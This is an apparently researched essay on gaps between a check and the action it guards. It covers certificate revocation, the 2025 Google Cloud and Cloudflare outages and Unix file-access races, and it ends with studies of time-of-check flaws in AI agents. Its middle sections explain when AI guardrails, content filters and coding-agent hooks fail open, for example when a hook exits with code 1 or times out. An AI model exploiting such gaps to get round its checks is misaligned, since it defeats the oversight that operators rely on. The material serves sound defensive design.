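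CAs are abandoning live queries. Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service, which had handled about 340 billion queries a month at its peak, on 6 August 2025. Aas gives privacy as the main reason, because each query showed the CA which site someone at a particular internet address was visiting. The service also used considerable resources. Three months earlier, Let's Encrypt had begun rejecting requests for must-staple certificates, which can't work without OCSP answers. Google's CA postponed the removal of OCSP support to 1 May 2026, giving customers more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

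Firefox has used CRLite for all desktop users since version 137. Mozilla planned to turn off OCSP in version 142 for domain-validated certificates, for which the CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain. A later Mozilla release request covers rolling out CRLite to Android. Chrome relies on CRLSets. It is less clear what Apple's Safari uses. Huston's table from April 2026 lists it as using OCSP, but the table's Firefox entry doesn't mention the change. No browser can make an OCSP query about a current Let's Encrypt certificate, because these certificates no longer include an OCSP address.

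An AI agent often connects to a supplier's website through a software library instead of a browser, so it may have neither CRLite nor CRLSets. Huston notes that many such libraries accept the certificate when an OCSP query gets no answer. Unless the agent's developers add a check against the CA's published lists, the agent may accept a stolen Let's Encrypt certificate until it expires.

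## What happens when the checking service itself goes down

A browser that can't reach a certificate authority can still open the page, because the check is separate from the connection. Large cloud companies often put the check in the path of every request, so if the checking software crashes, the requests fail too. This happened at Google Cloud in June 2025 and at Cloudflare in November 2025, both times because the software received new data it couldn't handle.

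### Blank fields at Google Cloud

When a program sends a request to Google's cloud services, a component called Service Control checks that the request is authorised, complies with policy and is within the customer's usage quota. Google's report on the outage, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the fault to a quota check that Google added on 29 May.

Google installed the new code one region at a time, so that any fault would appear in one place first. But the faulty part ran only after a certain change to the policy data, and nobody made that change during the installation. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy update with blank fields entered the database, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same data and crashed again.

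Google's services then rejected requests from outside. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), which collects Google's updates, lists dozens of affected products, including Gmail, Google Drive and the interface to the Gemini AI models. Ventrata, the customer that reproduced the report, had trouble processing orders and payments from its web checkout.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, and within 40 minutes they had turned off the new check everywhere using its emergency off switch. Most regions had recovered by 12:48, but Iowa took another hour. As the copies of Service Control there restarted, they all queried the same database at once and overloaded it, because Google hadn't programmed them to wait a random and increasing time between attempts. A company's agents could overload a guardrail in the same way if they all retried as soon as it restarted.

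Switching off the quota check was a manual way of failing open, and Google promised to make failing open automatic. It would separate Service Control's functions so that requests could still go through if one check failed. It also promised to send new data to its regions gradually, even where the business wanted the same data everywhere at once.

Google's status page depended on the infrastructure that had failed, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers' monitoring ran on Google Cloud and failed too. If the food distributor had hosted both its guardrail and its alarms there, the guardrail could have stopped checking payments without anyone getting an alert.

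### An oversized file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and filters the traffic. One of its filters, Bot Management, scores each request with a machine-learning model, and site owners can use the scores to block bots. The model relies on a file that lists the traits, or "features", used for scoring. To keep up with new kinds of bot, Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

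At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produced the file, as Cloudflare (2025) explained the same day. The query behind the file could now see a second set of tables, so it returned many duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features and the software had room for 200, but the new file contained more than 200. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, which would make only about 120 features, and doesn't explain the difference.)

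At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, and it kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which ran elsewhere, went down by coincidence. They eventually stopped the automatic updates and restored an earlier file. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing such outages, puts the failure at about two hours and ten minutes without explaining the shorter figure.

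The same bad file affected Cloudflare's services in different ways. (A proxy is the software that passes requests between visitors and websites, and Cloudflare was replacing its old one.)

| Service | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New proxy | Crashed | Visitors got an error page |
| Old proxy | Gave every request a bot score of zero | Sites that blocked bots also blocked many real visitors |
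| Access, which checks logins to companies' applications | Refused new logins | Nobody whose login failed got in; people already logged in could continue |
| Email Security | Lost one source of data on senders | Mail still arrived, with less accurate spam detection |

The old proxy replaced a missing score with the score of an obvious bot. The site owners' rules could not distinguish the two, so they blocked everyone. If the default had been a high score, the same rules would have let every bot in. The earlier example, in which a timeout becomes "no revocation found", is the same mistake with the opposite result. A guardrail can prevent it by giving a missing answer its own value, which no rule can confuse with a real result.

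Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as data from customers, to add more emergency off switches and to review how its software handles errors. Before it had finished, one of its existing off switches caused another outage. On 5 December, engineers used the switch on a rule to disable an internal testing tool, and the change reached every server within seconds. Nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before, and a bug that had existed for many years made the old proxy return errors. The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare handles, according to Cloudflare (2025).

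The company then promised to replace what it called "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in its critical systems. If a configuration file is corrupt or too large, the software will log the error and either use a known good version or pass traffic without a score. Some services will probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

The December change was part of an urgent effort to protect customers from a security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) uses such urgent fixes as an example of a trade-off between security and reliability. Failing open makes the opposite trade, keeping websites available by letting some unchecked traffic through.

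### Quotas, bot scores and access

Google and Cloudflare both decided to fail open more often, whereas OFSI criticised Wise for leaving a card active during an unresolved check. These positions are compatible because wrongly allowing a request does much less harm when the check is for bots or quotas than when it is for sanctions. If bot scoring stops for three hours, some bots will copy web pages or try stolen passwords, but most visitors are legitimate and the site may have other defences. If a quota check stops, some customers will use more computing than they should, but Google can usually charge them later. The distributor can't undo a payment to a sanctioned supplier, and a legitimate supplier will rarely mind being paid three hours late.

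As the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) points out, Service Control handles authorisation as well as quotas. Google's report promises that the service's functions will fail open and makes no exception for authorisation. Taken literally, this would let strangers read a customer's stored files whenever the authorisation check crashed. Google presumably doesn't intend that, since its engineers bypassed only the quota check during the outage. Separating the functions would also let Service Control fail open on quotas and closed on authorisation.

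Cloudflare pointed out that nobody whose login failed during its outage had reached the application behind it, and it did not promise to let such people in next time. In 2026, after completing the repairs, Cloudflare said its systems now use the last good configuration where possible, which it calls "fail stale". Otherwise, each product fails open or closed, depending on whether a reduced service is better than none. Under this test, Bot Management fails open. The test is less helpful for a login check because it doesn't account for the harm that a wrongly admitted person could do.

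During both outages, Cloudflare's security systems also kept its own engineers from using the tools they needed for the repair. Cloudflare built backup authorisation routes for 18 important services instead of letting those systems fail open, and more than 200 people practised using the routes in April 2026. The distributor could similarly keep a second way to complete a sanctions check, such as having a manager look up the supplier on the treasury's website.

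A quota can also protect against serious harm. Suppose a fault makes the purchasing agent place the same $5,000 order every minute, and only a daily spending limit of $10,000 would stop it. If the service that counts the spending is down for three hours and the guardrail fails open, the agent can place 180 orders worth $900,000. The guardrail could instead fall back on a small fixed allowance that it tracks itself, so that the agent could still make a few routine purchases during an outage.

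### Testing a new list before using it

Simple tests would have caught the bad data in both outages. Google's software could have rejected a policy with blank fields, and Cloudflare's could have rejected a file with more than 200 features. Cloudflare now requires its services to confirm, before processing anything, that the systems they depend on are in the expected state. AI reviewers check new code against this and other rules.

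A guardrail can test a new sanctions list in the same way before replacing the old one. It can check that the file is complete, that every entry has a name and that the number of entries is plausible. It can also search the file for several names that should still be there. These tests would catch a broken download that leaves an empty list.

Such tests take seconds, so they add almost nothing to the staleness of a good file. They cause a longer delay when they wrongly reject one. Suppose the guardrail rejects any list that has grown by more than 10 percent since the last version. The list in the Starling case had 3,088 people, so adding 309 names at once would trigger a rejection. The guardrail would then keep using the old list until somebody reviewed the new one, although a quick update matters most when many names are added.

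Treating additions and removals differently would be safer. For a list of forbidden suppliers, the guardrail can apply correctly formatted additions at once and ask a person to confirm any unusually large removal. Until the person confirms it, the guardrail will refuse some suppliers that are lawful again. For a list of approved suppliers, it should apply removals at once and hold large batches of additions for confirmation. The format check still matters because some matching software might treat an entry with a blank name as a match for every supplier.

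### Releasing a list in stages

A company can also limit the damage from a bad file by sending it to a few machines first. If they work, it sends the file to more machines, and if they fail, it withdraws the file. Cloudflare already released new software this way, starting with its employees and then its free customers. But it sent configuration changes everywhere within seconds, including both changes that caused outages. Google had gradually released the code for its new quota check, but not the data that triggered the fault.

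Cloudflare has since built a system called Snapstone, which releases configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. Cloudflare accepted that staged releases would be slower, and wrote in *Code Orange* that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

Sanctions lists are one of the exceptions. Suppose a bank checks for a new list every hour and then takes another hour to release it in stages. The last accounts would get the new list 60 to 120 minutes after a designation. At MidFirst, the first of the five large transactions came 84 minutes after the designation. If it had involved one of those last accounts, it would have had a 60 percent chance of going through. Without staging, hourly screening could have stopped it every time.

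Staging also reveals only the faults that somebody looks for. Cloudflare's bad file caused visible errors at once, but Starling's faulty screening ran for more than five years without crashing, so counting errors on the first few machines would not have revealed it. A bank could submit a newly listed name to those machines and confirm that they stop it. Since this takes seconds, the bank could shorten each stage to a few minutes.

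The distributor may have only one guardrail, so it can't divide its machines into groups. But it can run the new list alongside the old one for a few minutes and screen its last hundred payments against both. If the new list flags 60 of them, the file is probably faulty.

### Going back to the last good copy

Cloudflare ended the November outage by putting back an old file, and its software now does this automatically if it can't read a new one. Using an old file does little harm to bot detection. At worst, Cloudflare expects to lose the fine adjustments it makes in response to the latest traffic.

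A sanctions list becomes more dangerous to use as it ages. Suppose the distributor's guardrail rejects a faulty file at 18:00 on Friday and nobody investigates until 09:00 on Monday. If the last good copy was current on Friday evening, it could be missing 63 hours of designations by Monday morning. With a freshness limit of 24 hours, the guardrail would stop using that copy on Saturday evening. Using the last good copy therefore only postpones the choice between failing open, failing closed and holding payments, though a day is often enough time to repair a file.

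The guardrail also needs to raise an alarm as soon as it starts using an old copy. Otherwise nobody may notice, because the agent keeps working and every check still returns an answer.

A company that goes back to Monday's list because Tuesday's has an error also loses the names designated on Tuesday. If the guardrail can still read those names in the faulty file, it should add them to the old copy.

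### How AI guardrails handle their own failures

AI guardrails handle failures in different ways. Microsoft runs a content filter alongside the OpenAI models it hosts for other companies. The filter uses separate models to check both the user's prompt and the answer for hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm content. If the filter is down or too slow, the customer still gets the answer, unfiltered, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*.

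The response includes an error entry that marks the contents as unfiltered, and Microsoft advises developers to check for it. But the response carries the code 200, the web's standard sign of success, so a program that checks only the code will treat the unfiltered answer as a normal one. Developers can make the application fail closed by discarding every answer that has the error entry.

A failure of Google's safety filter had the opposite effect. Google Cloud (2026) reported that a configuration change on 27 February 2026 disrupted the filtering service that supports all Gemini models. For 1 hour and 58 minutes, customers in several US regions and on Google's global service got more errors than usual. The filter failed closed for the requests that returned errors. Google doesn't say whether it designed the filter to do this, or whether any requests went through unfiltered.

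Most of the errors that pay-as-you-go customers received were of a type that normally means the caller has sent too many requests, so these customers had no sign that a safety filter was the cause. Google Cloud's first notice, *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026), mentioned only a recent configuration change. Google named the filter five days later. It promised better validation of changes and better monitoring, but it did not repeat the promise to fail open that it had made after the quota outage.

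Coding agents, which write and run software, often let users add checks called hooks. A hook is a small program that runs at a set point, such as just before the agent executes a command, and can block the action. In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the action goes ahead by default if the hook crashes or times out. Cursor's *Hooks* recommends the "failClosed" setting, which blocks the action instead, for security-critical hooks.

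People also use hooks to tidy up code or collect statistics. Failing open is a reasonable default for those uses, since a developer wouldn't want a broken formatting script to stop all work. But it is a poor default for a payment check, so whoever installs one has to remember to change the setting.

cdot65's *Cursor Hooks API*, which documents a security scanner for Cursor, gives a sample configuration that still leaves "failClosed" at its default of false. It also sets the time limit to 5,000, which Cursor counts in seconds, so the hook could run for 83 minutes before timing out. The intended unit may have been milliseconds.

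The rules in a hook can also be out of date. Cursor sends centrally managed hooks to a company's computers every thirty minutes, so if a manager adds a rule against paying a certain supplier, an agent on one of those computers may work without the new rule for up to half an hour.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also usually fails open. When a hook finishes, it returns a number called an exit code. By convention, 0 means success and 1 means failure, but in most cases only 2 makes Claude Code block the action. The Prompt Shelf quotes Anthropic's warning that an exit code of 1 lets the action proceed. A payment check that crashes and exits with code 1 would therefore let the payment through. An error notice appears in the session record, where the user can see it, according to *Claude Code Hooks Explained*. Newer versions have an "onFailure" setting that can block the action instead,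 as claude.nagdy.me explains.

Claude Code does fail closed in one case, when a hook calls a tool on another server for a decision and Claude Code can't read the reply. It then refuses the action that the hook was checking. Anthropic explains that the action proceeds if the server isn't connected or the tool reports an error. In all three cases, the distributor's guardrail can't determine whether the supplier is under sanctions. Anthropic recommends using Claude Code's permission system, rather than a hook, for rules that must always hold.

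Failing closed can't prevent an action if the check runs after it. docs.rs' *codex-cli-sdk 0.0.1* documents a library that lets other programs work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The library's hooks fail open by default if they time out, though developers can change this. But the hooks run after Codex has acted, so blocking affects only what the other program sees. To stop an action before it happens, developers have to use a separate approval function.

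| Guardrail | What happens on failure | How to change it | What the caller learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's content filter | The answer arrives unfiltered | Discard answers that have the error entry | An error entry in a response marked as successful |
| Google's Gemini safety filter, February 2026 | Some requests failed | Google mentioned no setting | An overload error that didn't name the filter |
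| Cursor's hooks | The action proceeds | Set "failClosed" to true | The rules on exit codes mention no notice |
| Anthropic's Claude Code hooks | The action usually proceeds | Set "onFailure" to "block" | An error notice in the session record |
| docs.rs' Codex library hooks, on timeout | The event passes through | Choose "FailClosed", though Codex has already acted | Nothing, because the event passes silently |

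Some companies send all their AI traffic through a gateway, which can apply the same guardrail to every model they use. WSO2 describes a gateway that lets an administrator set the error handling separately for the request to the model and for its response. This could suit the distributor, because the request might only ask about peanut butter prices while the response might include an order to pay someone. The administrator could let the request through unchecked and hold the response until the guardrail recovers.

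There seem to be no public measurements from 2025 or 2026 of how often AI guardrails fail or how much delay they add. Google's incident lasted 118 minutes, but one incident can't show how often such failures happen. Even if every request had failed during that time, the outage would have taken up only about 0.02 percent of a year.

Even a low failure rate affects many tasks when each one needs several checks. If each check fails 0.1 percent of the time and a task needs 30 checks, the chance of at least one failure is:

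1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%

A guardrail that fails closed would then interrupt about one task in 33, and one that fails open would let the same share of tasks run with an unchecked step. The formula assumes that failures are independent, but the outages at Google and Cloudflare lasted for hours. In practice, most tasks would probably finish without trouble, and nearly every task during an outage would have a step that could not be checked. The distributor could therefore learn little from an average failure rate about how many payments its agent could make unchecked in one afternoon.

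## File-access races in Unix

A guardrail that never crashes and always has a current list still has a check-to-use gap. Programs on Unix and related operating systems, such as Linux and macOS, can have a similar gap when they open files, and an attacker can often time a change to fall within it.

### The access-then-open race

Unix normally runs a program with the permissions of the user who starts it, but some programs need more. A printing program, for example, may have to write to a queue that ordinary users can't access. The administrator can let it run as "root", the account that can read and change every file. A user could then ask the program to print somebody else's private file.

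In 1979 Unix gained a system call, "access", that seems intended for this problem. (A system call is a request from a program to the kernel, the core of the operating system.) The program gives "access" a file name, and the kernel reports whether the user who started the program may read that file. If so, the program calls "open" with the same name. *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) explains that each call is atomic, meaning that nothing can change in the middle of it, but that things can change between the two calls.

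An attacker can therefore make the name refer to a different file between the two calls. The table adapts an example from *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* by Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues.

| Step | Printing program | Attacker | File that "report" now refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls "access" on "report" and gets the answer yes | | The attacker's own file |
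| 2 | | Deletes "report" and creates a link with the same name | A secret file |
| 3 | Calls "open" on "report" as root | | The secret file |
| 4 | Prints the contents | | The secret file |

The kernel made no mistake. The attacker was allowed to read the first file, and root was allowed to open the second.

The general problem is older than "access". Tsafrir and colleagues trace its description to McPhee, who wrote in 1974 about changes made between a validity check and the operation that depends on it. By September 2007, the US National Vulnerability Database listed 450 vulnerabilities to attacks that use links in this way, including some in Firefox and OpenOffice.

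### A flaw in the program and a way to exploit it

In *Race Conditions, Files, and Security Flaws*, Bishop (1995) examined why these races arise and found that most races in Unix programs involve files. In *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, Bishop and Dilger (1996) distinguished the flaw in a program from the conditions in its environment that let someone exploit it.

Their "programming condition" holds when a program makes two calls, the second relies on the result of the first, and the file name could come to refer to something else between the calls. Their "environmental condition" holds when an untrusted user can make that change. An attack requires both conditions. If only trusted users can alter the folder containing the file, the code still has the flaw, but nobody can exploit it.

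Whether a program is vulnerable to these races depends partly on who can change each folder in the file's path. Someone who can't change the file /work/ann/report may still be able to replace the folder "ann" with another that contains a different "report". The same program can therefore be safe on one computer and vulnerable on another.

Bishop and Dilger wrote a tool that searches a program's source code for suspicious pairs of calls and leaves a person to judge the environment the program runs in. They tried it on sendmail, a mail program that attackers had often exploited. The tool reported 24 pairs, of which five were real flaws. One let a user loosen the permissions on another person's file and so read confidential files or mail. Bishop and Dilger also showed that no tool can correctly decide for every program whether it has an exploitable flaw of this kind.

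The next version of sendmail fixed that flaw on systems that had a call for changing permissions through a file descriptor. A descriptor is a number that the kernel gives a program when it opens a file. The descriptor refers to the file itself instead of its name, so it still leads to the original file if somebody deletes the name or points it elsewhere.

### Making the attacker win fifteen races

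The "access" call accepts only a name, so a handle doesn't make it safe. Dean and Hu examined whether a program could still combine "access" and "open" securely without any change to the kernel. They proved that no fixed sequence of calls can do it under these assumptions:

- The program can check the user's permission only through the file's name.
- No call both checks the permission and returns a handle to the file.
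- The attacker can make a change between any two of the program's calls.

In the proof, the attacker puts the permitted file in place just before each permission check and the secret file just after it, however many checks the program makes. Every check therefore examines the permitted file, and every other call reaches the secret one. The results never contradict each other, so the program cannot detect the swaps from them.

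The proof does not apply to a program that gives up its extra privileges before it opens the file, but the system calls for doing this differ between versions of Unix. Dean and Hu wanted a method that would work on all of them, so they reconsidered the proof's last assumption, since a real attacker might sometimes be too slow.

Researchers wrote an attack on the usual Unix sequence of checking permission to use a file with `access` and then opening it with `open`, and ran it about a million times on each of several computers. On two single-processor machines, it succeeded 14 times in a million attempts on one and once in 1.5 million on the other. On a machine with two processors, where the attack could run at the same time as the program it targeted, it succeeded 117,573 times in a million, or about 12 percent.

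Their defence makes the attacker win many such races in a row. The program calls "access" and "open", then repeats the pair k times and confirms each time that it has opened the same file as before. The attacker has to present the permitted file to every "access" and the same secret file to every "open". There are 2k + 2 calls with 2k + 1 gaps between them, and the attacker must switch files in every gap. If each switch succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

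P(attack succeeds) ≈ p^(2k+1)

With k = 7, the attacker has to win 15 races. Dean and Hu took 0.1 as roughly the highest realistic value of p, which makes the chance of winning all 15 races 10^−15. The 12 percent they measured on the two-processor machine raises that chance to about 10^−14. Even at those odds, an attacker who made a million attempts every ten hours would need around 100,000 years on average to succeed.

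Dean and Hu ran an experiment that seemed to support the formula. They added pauses of random length to the program, which made the races much easier to win. On Linux, the attack then succeeded in 99,992 of 100,000 attempts against the ordinary pair, 43,479 against one extra round and 550 against five. Each round cut the success rate by more than half.

Dean and Hu acknowledged that the method's assumption of independent races was "obviously not realistic". They wrote that an attacker who could keep exactly in step with the program might win nearly all the races, and their own attack did this when they used pauses of fixed length. They relied on random delays to prevent it.

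### How the attacker took control of the timing

Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) broke the defence a year later, in a paper that reused the original paper's main title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. With k = 7, their attack succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris.

The attacker supplies the file name, and Borisov and colleagues chose names that took the kernel a very long time to look up. They built mazes of nested folders and links, which on Linux could contain more than 80,000 folders. During each call the kernel almost always had to fetch part of the maze from disk, which made the program wait. Unix also records when a link was last used, so the attacker could tell when a call had begun and switch the files then. The random delays didn't help, because the attacker no longer had to guess when to act.

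Adding rounds did not stop the attack either. With k = 100, which requires the attacker to win 201 races, it still succeeded in 22 of 100 trials on Linux, 83 on Solaris and 100 on FreeBSD. With larger mazes, it succeeded in 83 of 100 trials on Linux against 1,000 rounds. Borisov and colleagues then strengthened the defence by putting its calls in random order, but still defeated it in 19 to 88 percent of trials.

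The FreeBSD result for k = 7 shows how far off the estimate of p was. If an attacker wins 15 races in a row 92 percent of the time, the chance of winning each one is:

0.92^(1/15) ≈ 0.9945

Dean and Hu had measured p, the chance of winning one race, with an attack that depended largely on luck, then multiplied the chances as if the races were independent. But the mazes slowed every call, so an attacker who could win one race could win the rest in the same way. The experiment with random pauses had confirmed the multiplication only for the kind of attacker it used.

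Hu later wrote that Borisov and colleagues had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" the scheme. Hu added that the theory was still valid but applied only when the attacker had a real chance of losing.

Dean and Hu concluded that faster processors made the race harder to win, because attacks on their program succeeded more often on a computer from the early 1990s (1,316 times in a million) than on newer single-processor machines. But Borisov and colleagues expected their attack to get stronger as processors improved, because its mazes take advantage of how slow disks are compared with processors.

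Tsafrir and colleagues (2008) kept the repeated checks but stopped the attacker from controlling the gaps. Their program looks up one folder at a time and finishes all its rounds of checks on that folder before moving to the next, so each lookup is short however long the path is.

To test this, they gave a simulated attacker an unrealistic advantage by having the program announce each step before taking it. They then estimated how long an attack would take on average. On the most vulnerable of five computers, it was just over a month against seven rounds and 53 years against nine. When files were stored on another machine across a network, the estimate for nine rounds was only about ten months on one computer. They acknowledged that the tests were not a proof, and that the method was robust only if attackers couldn't find another way to slow the program down consistently, which is how attackers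 had defeated Dean and Hu's method.

A few months later, in *Portably Preventing File Race Attacks with User-Mode Path Resolution*, Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues (2008) described a method that follows the path inside the program. Unlike their first method, it does not rely on probability, and it is considerably faster. Their earlier paper had outlined how this could work, with the program itself opening each folder, reading the permissions through the handle and checking whether the user may go further.

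That requires the program to reproduce the kernel's permission rules correctly. *File System Manipulation*, a guide for Fedora Linux programmers, advises against trying because the rules are complex and races are hard to avoid while following a path. An error in the copied rules could give the wrong user access even without a race.

### Remedies that don't depend on luck

The simplest remedy is for the program to skip "access", temporarily take on the user's identity and call "open", so that the kernel checks the user's permission as part of opening the file. The Linux manual recommends this in a passage that arnout (2022) quotes in a reader's comment on the LWN news article *trusted_for() bounces off the merge window*. Arch Linux's copy of the manual still warns that calling "access" before "open" "creates a security hole".

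If a program does several things at once, changing its identity for one of them can affect the others, so Fedora's guide tells programmers to make the change in a separate process. Borisov and colleagues tested a version in which that process permanently gives up its privileges, opens the file and passes the handle back. On Linux this took 135 microseconds, compared with 30 for Dean and Hu's seven rounds and 3 for the unsafe pair. The delay could matter to a program that opens thousands of files a second, but not to an agent that pays a few invoices an hour.

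A change to the kernel would be faster. Dean and Hu suggested a new option for "open" that would make the kernel apply the user's permissions instead of the program's. The kernel would then check permissions and open the file in one atomic step, and programmers wouldn't have to manage user IDs.

Many other fixes rely on handles, because a program can inspect, read and change a file through the same handle without looking up its name again. But a handle doesn't contain everything needed to decide whether the user has permission. Some researchers had proposed opening the file first and then checking its permissions through the handle. Tsafrir and colleagues explain that this fails when a file's own settings let everyone read it but the folder around it is private, because the handle gives no information about the folder. Deutsche Bank had a similar problem when it screened the streaming service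 Okko without knowing who owned it.

### Why a payment can't lock a government's list

Dean and Hu extended their proof beyond files to any case where a program can't check something and acquire it in one atomic step, provided the attacker can win the races. The food distributor is partly in this position, because the treasury controls the sanctions list, the bank controls the money, and no system controls both. In Unix, the kernel controls both the permission and the file, so it can keep both from changing for the instant it needs.

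To make the check and the payment atomic, the treasury would have to freeze its list while each payment went through. No treasury is likely to agree to that, because thousands of banks make payments all day. It could almost never update the list, and a bank with a slow computer could delay a designation.

A bank can check its own copy of the list and release the money in a single database operation. This is worth doing because it prevents the copy from being updated between the check and the release. But if the copy is a day old, the payment still depends on day-old information.

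The distributor's other lookups differ in who controls the record.

| Lookup | Who controls the record | Who carries out the action | Can one atomic step do both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment credential | The bank | The bank | Yes |
| Sanctions | The treasury | The bank | No |
| Recall | The manufacturer and the regulator | The seller | No |

A guardrail that looks up the payment credential in the bank's revocation record and then pays repeats the access-then-open mistake. The distributor should make sure the bank checks the record again when it authorises the payment and rejects a revoked card. The guardrail's lookup can still keep the agent from negotiating an order it can't pay for, but the distributor no longer depends on that lookup for safety.

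Dropping privileges also works where the bank or the distributor sets the permission. Suppose a junior employee who may spend up to $500 asks the purchasing agent for supplies. If the agent pays with a company card that has a $50,000 limit, it is like the printing program running as root. If it pays with a card limited to $500, the bank enforces the employee's limit at the moment of payment. This doesn't help with sanctions, which forbid the payment no matter who at the distributor makes it.

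Dean and Hu's method of repeating the check and the action can't be used for payments. Both must be harmless to repeat, as opening a file to read it usually is. An agent that repeated a payment to confirm that the supplier was still the same would send the money again each time.

### Gaps that a supplier can stretch

Shortening the gap helps the distributor more reliably than it helps the printing program, because a supplier normally can't choose when the treasury will designate it. If a designation is equally likely at any moment, cutting the gap from forty minutes to ten seconds makes it 240 times less likely that one will fall within the gap.

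But a supplier may be able to lengthen the gap, as Borisov and colleagues did with their mazes. It could dispute the delivery slot or send the agent a long contract to read. If this stretches the gap from forty minutes to four days, a designation in between becomes about 144 times as likely. A distributor that judged the risk from an average gap of forty minutes in its logs would be making Dean and Hu's mistake. The remedy, similar to Tsafrir and colleagues', is to put the check where the other side can't prolong what follows, in this case just before payment.

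The supplier's details are a more serious weakness, because somebody can change them on purpose. An entry in the distributor's purchasing system works much like a file name. "Harbour Foods" may refer to one bank account when the guardrail checks it and to another when the agent pays. A dishonest employee, or a thief with an employee's password, could change the account right after the check and change it back after the payment.

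Bishop and Dilger's two conditions suggest two defences. The distributor can change the program's surroundings by restricting who may edit supplier records. It can also correct the program itself by tying each approval to a fixed object instead of a name. The guardrail would approve a payment of $9,200 for a particular invoice to a particular company registration number and bank account. The payment software would compare these details with the payment it is about to make and refuse if any had changed.

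The same method works for goods, but only if the order specifies the lot. If the guardrail clears peanut butter from one lot and the warehouse substitutes another, the approval doesn't match the new lot, which needs its own check.

Tying the approval to an object ensures that the agent pays the company the guardrail checked, but not that paying this company is still legal. The UK sanctioned Okko's owner after Apple ordered a payment to Okko but before the money was transferred. The payee hadn't changed, so comparing the payment details would not have revealed the problem.

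## Changes between an AI agent's check and its action

On Linux, a program can check a file and open it within about three microseconds. An AI agent usually takes seconds between two tool calls, because it has to send the result of one call to a language model and wait for the model to generate the next one. If a person has to approve the next step, the gap can grow to hours or days.

Risky steps are also harder to find in an agent. The Unix printing program makes the same calls in the same order every time, so Bishop and Dilger's tool could look for dangerous pairs in its source code. An agent plans each task separately and may use different tools when it gets the same request again. Whatever it has read also stays in its context, the text that the model receives before each step, and an old result there looks the same as a new one.

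### TOCTOU-Bench and three defences

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, present what they call the first study of these flaws in agents built on language models. They built TOCTOU-Bench from AgentDojo, a collection of 97 tasks in which an agent works with simulated bank accounts, travel bookings, office files and Slack messages. They removed the tasks that test for hidden malicious instructions and those that need only one tool call, which left 66 tasks.

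For each task, they read the correct sequence of tool calls and looked for an early call that reads something and a later call that depends on it staying the same. They found such a pair in 56 of the 66 tasks. They then tried three defences on an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

One defence rewrites the user's request before the agent plans. A request to check whether a file exists and then open it becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at that moment. The rewriting reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 and made no safe plan vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong attribute the small effect to the wording of the tasks, which left the agent little choice of tools. Rewriting also can't help much if the agent has separate tools for reading and acting, because it still has to call one after the other.

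Another defence monitors the agent's calls. GPT-4o examined every ordered pair of tools in advance and labelled those that could form a check followed by a dependent action. The monitor halts the agent before it completes such a pair. The monitor found 25 percent of the vulnerable cases in the reference sequences, but only 14 percent of those in the sequences that the agent planned itself. GPT-4o labelled the pairs using only the tools' descriptions, whereas human labellers had also considered the request and the plan.

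The third defence replaces a flagged pair with one combined tool, so that the agent doesn't return to the model between the two calls. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. A change could still happen in the remaining 0.07 seconds, although Lilienthal and Hong call the combined tools atomic.

A combined tool may also repeat the wrong check. In one published example, the agent had to find the Slack channel where Alice had asked about a coffee mug and reply there. It listed the channels, read the messages in four of them and wrote a reply. The monitor then replaced the sending step with a tool that listed the channels again and sent the reply. But the agent had chosen the channel by reading the messages, so a new list of channels wouldn't have shown whether Alice had deleted her question in the meantime.

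With all three defences, the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of calls that the agent carried out) containing a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent. The 12 percent is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans (83 percent of the 66 tasks), and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 12 percent may include only the trajectories that the monitor flagged, since 14 percent of the 56 labelled tasks is about eight, and eight is 12 percent of 66. If so, the defences reduced the number of flagged tasks from about eight to five, and the count leaves out most of the flaws that people had found by hand.

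The study tested one model, which is now old. Its labels mark places where a change could do harm, but Lilienthal and Hong didn't measure how often a change would make the agent do something wrong. They timed the combined tools in isolation only in the Slack tasks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, found only two papers on changes between an agent's check and its action, this one and a study of agents that use web browsers.

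### Web pages that change before the click

A browser agent looks at a page, asks its model what to do and then clicks or types. The model typically takes 5 to 15 seconds, during which the page can change. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built nine pages and tested ten open-source agents on them and on five real websites, including Amazon and Yahoo Finance.

| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
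|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link the agent is about to click | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

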